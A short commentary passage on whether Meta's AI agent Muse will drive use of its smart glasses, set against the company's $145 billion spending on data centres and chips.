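Once Muse is available on Meta's glasses, the most useful figure would be the number of owners who use it there every week, which only Meta can publish. Zuckerberg is betting that people will want the glasses because of the agent. If most owners still use them mainly for podcasts and holiday photos, Meta will have a good eyewear business that didn't require $145 billion of data centres and chips.
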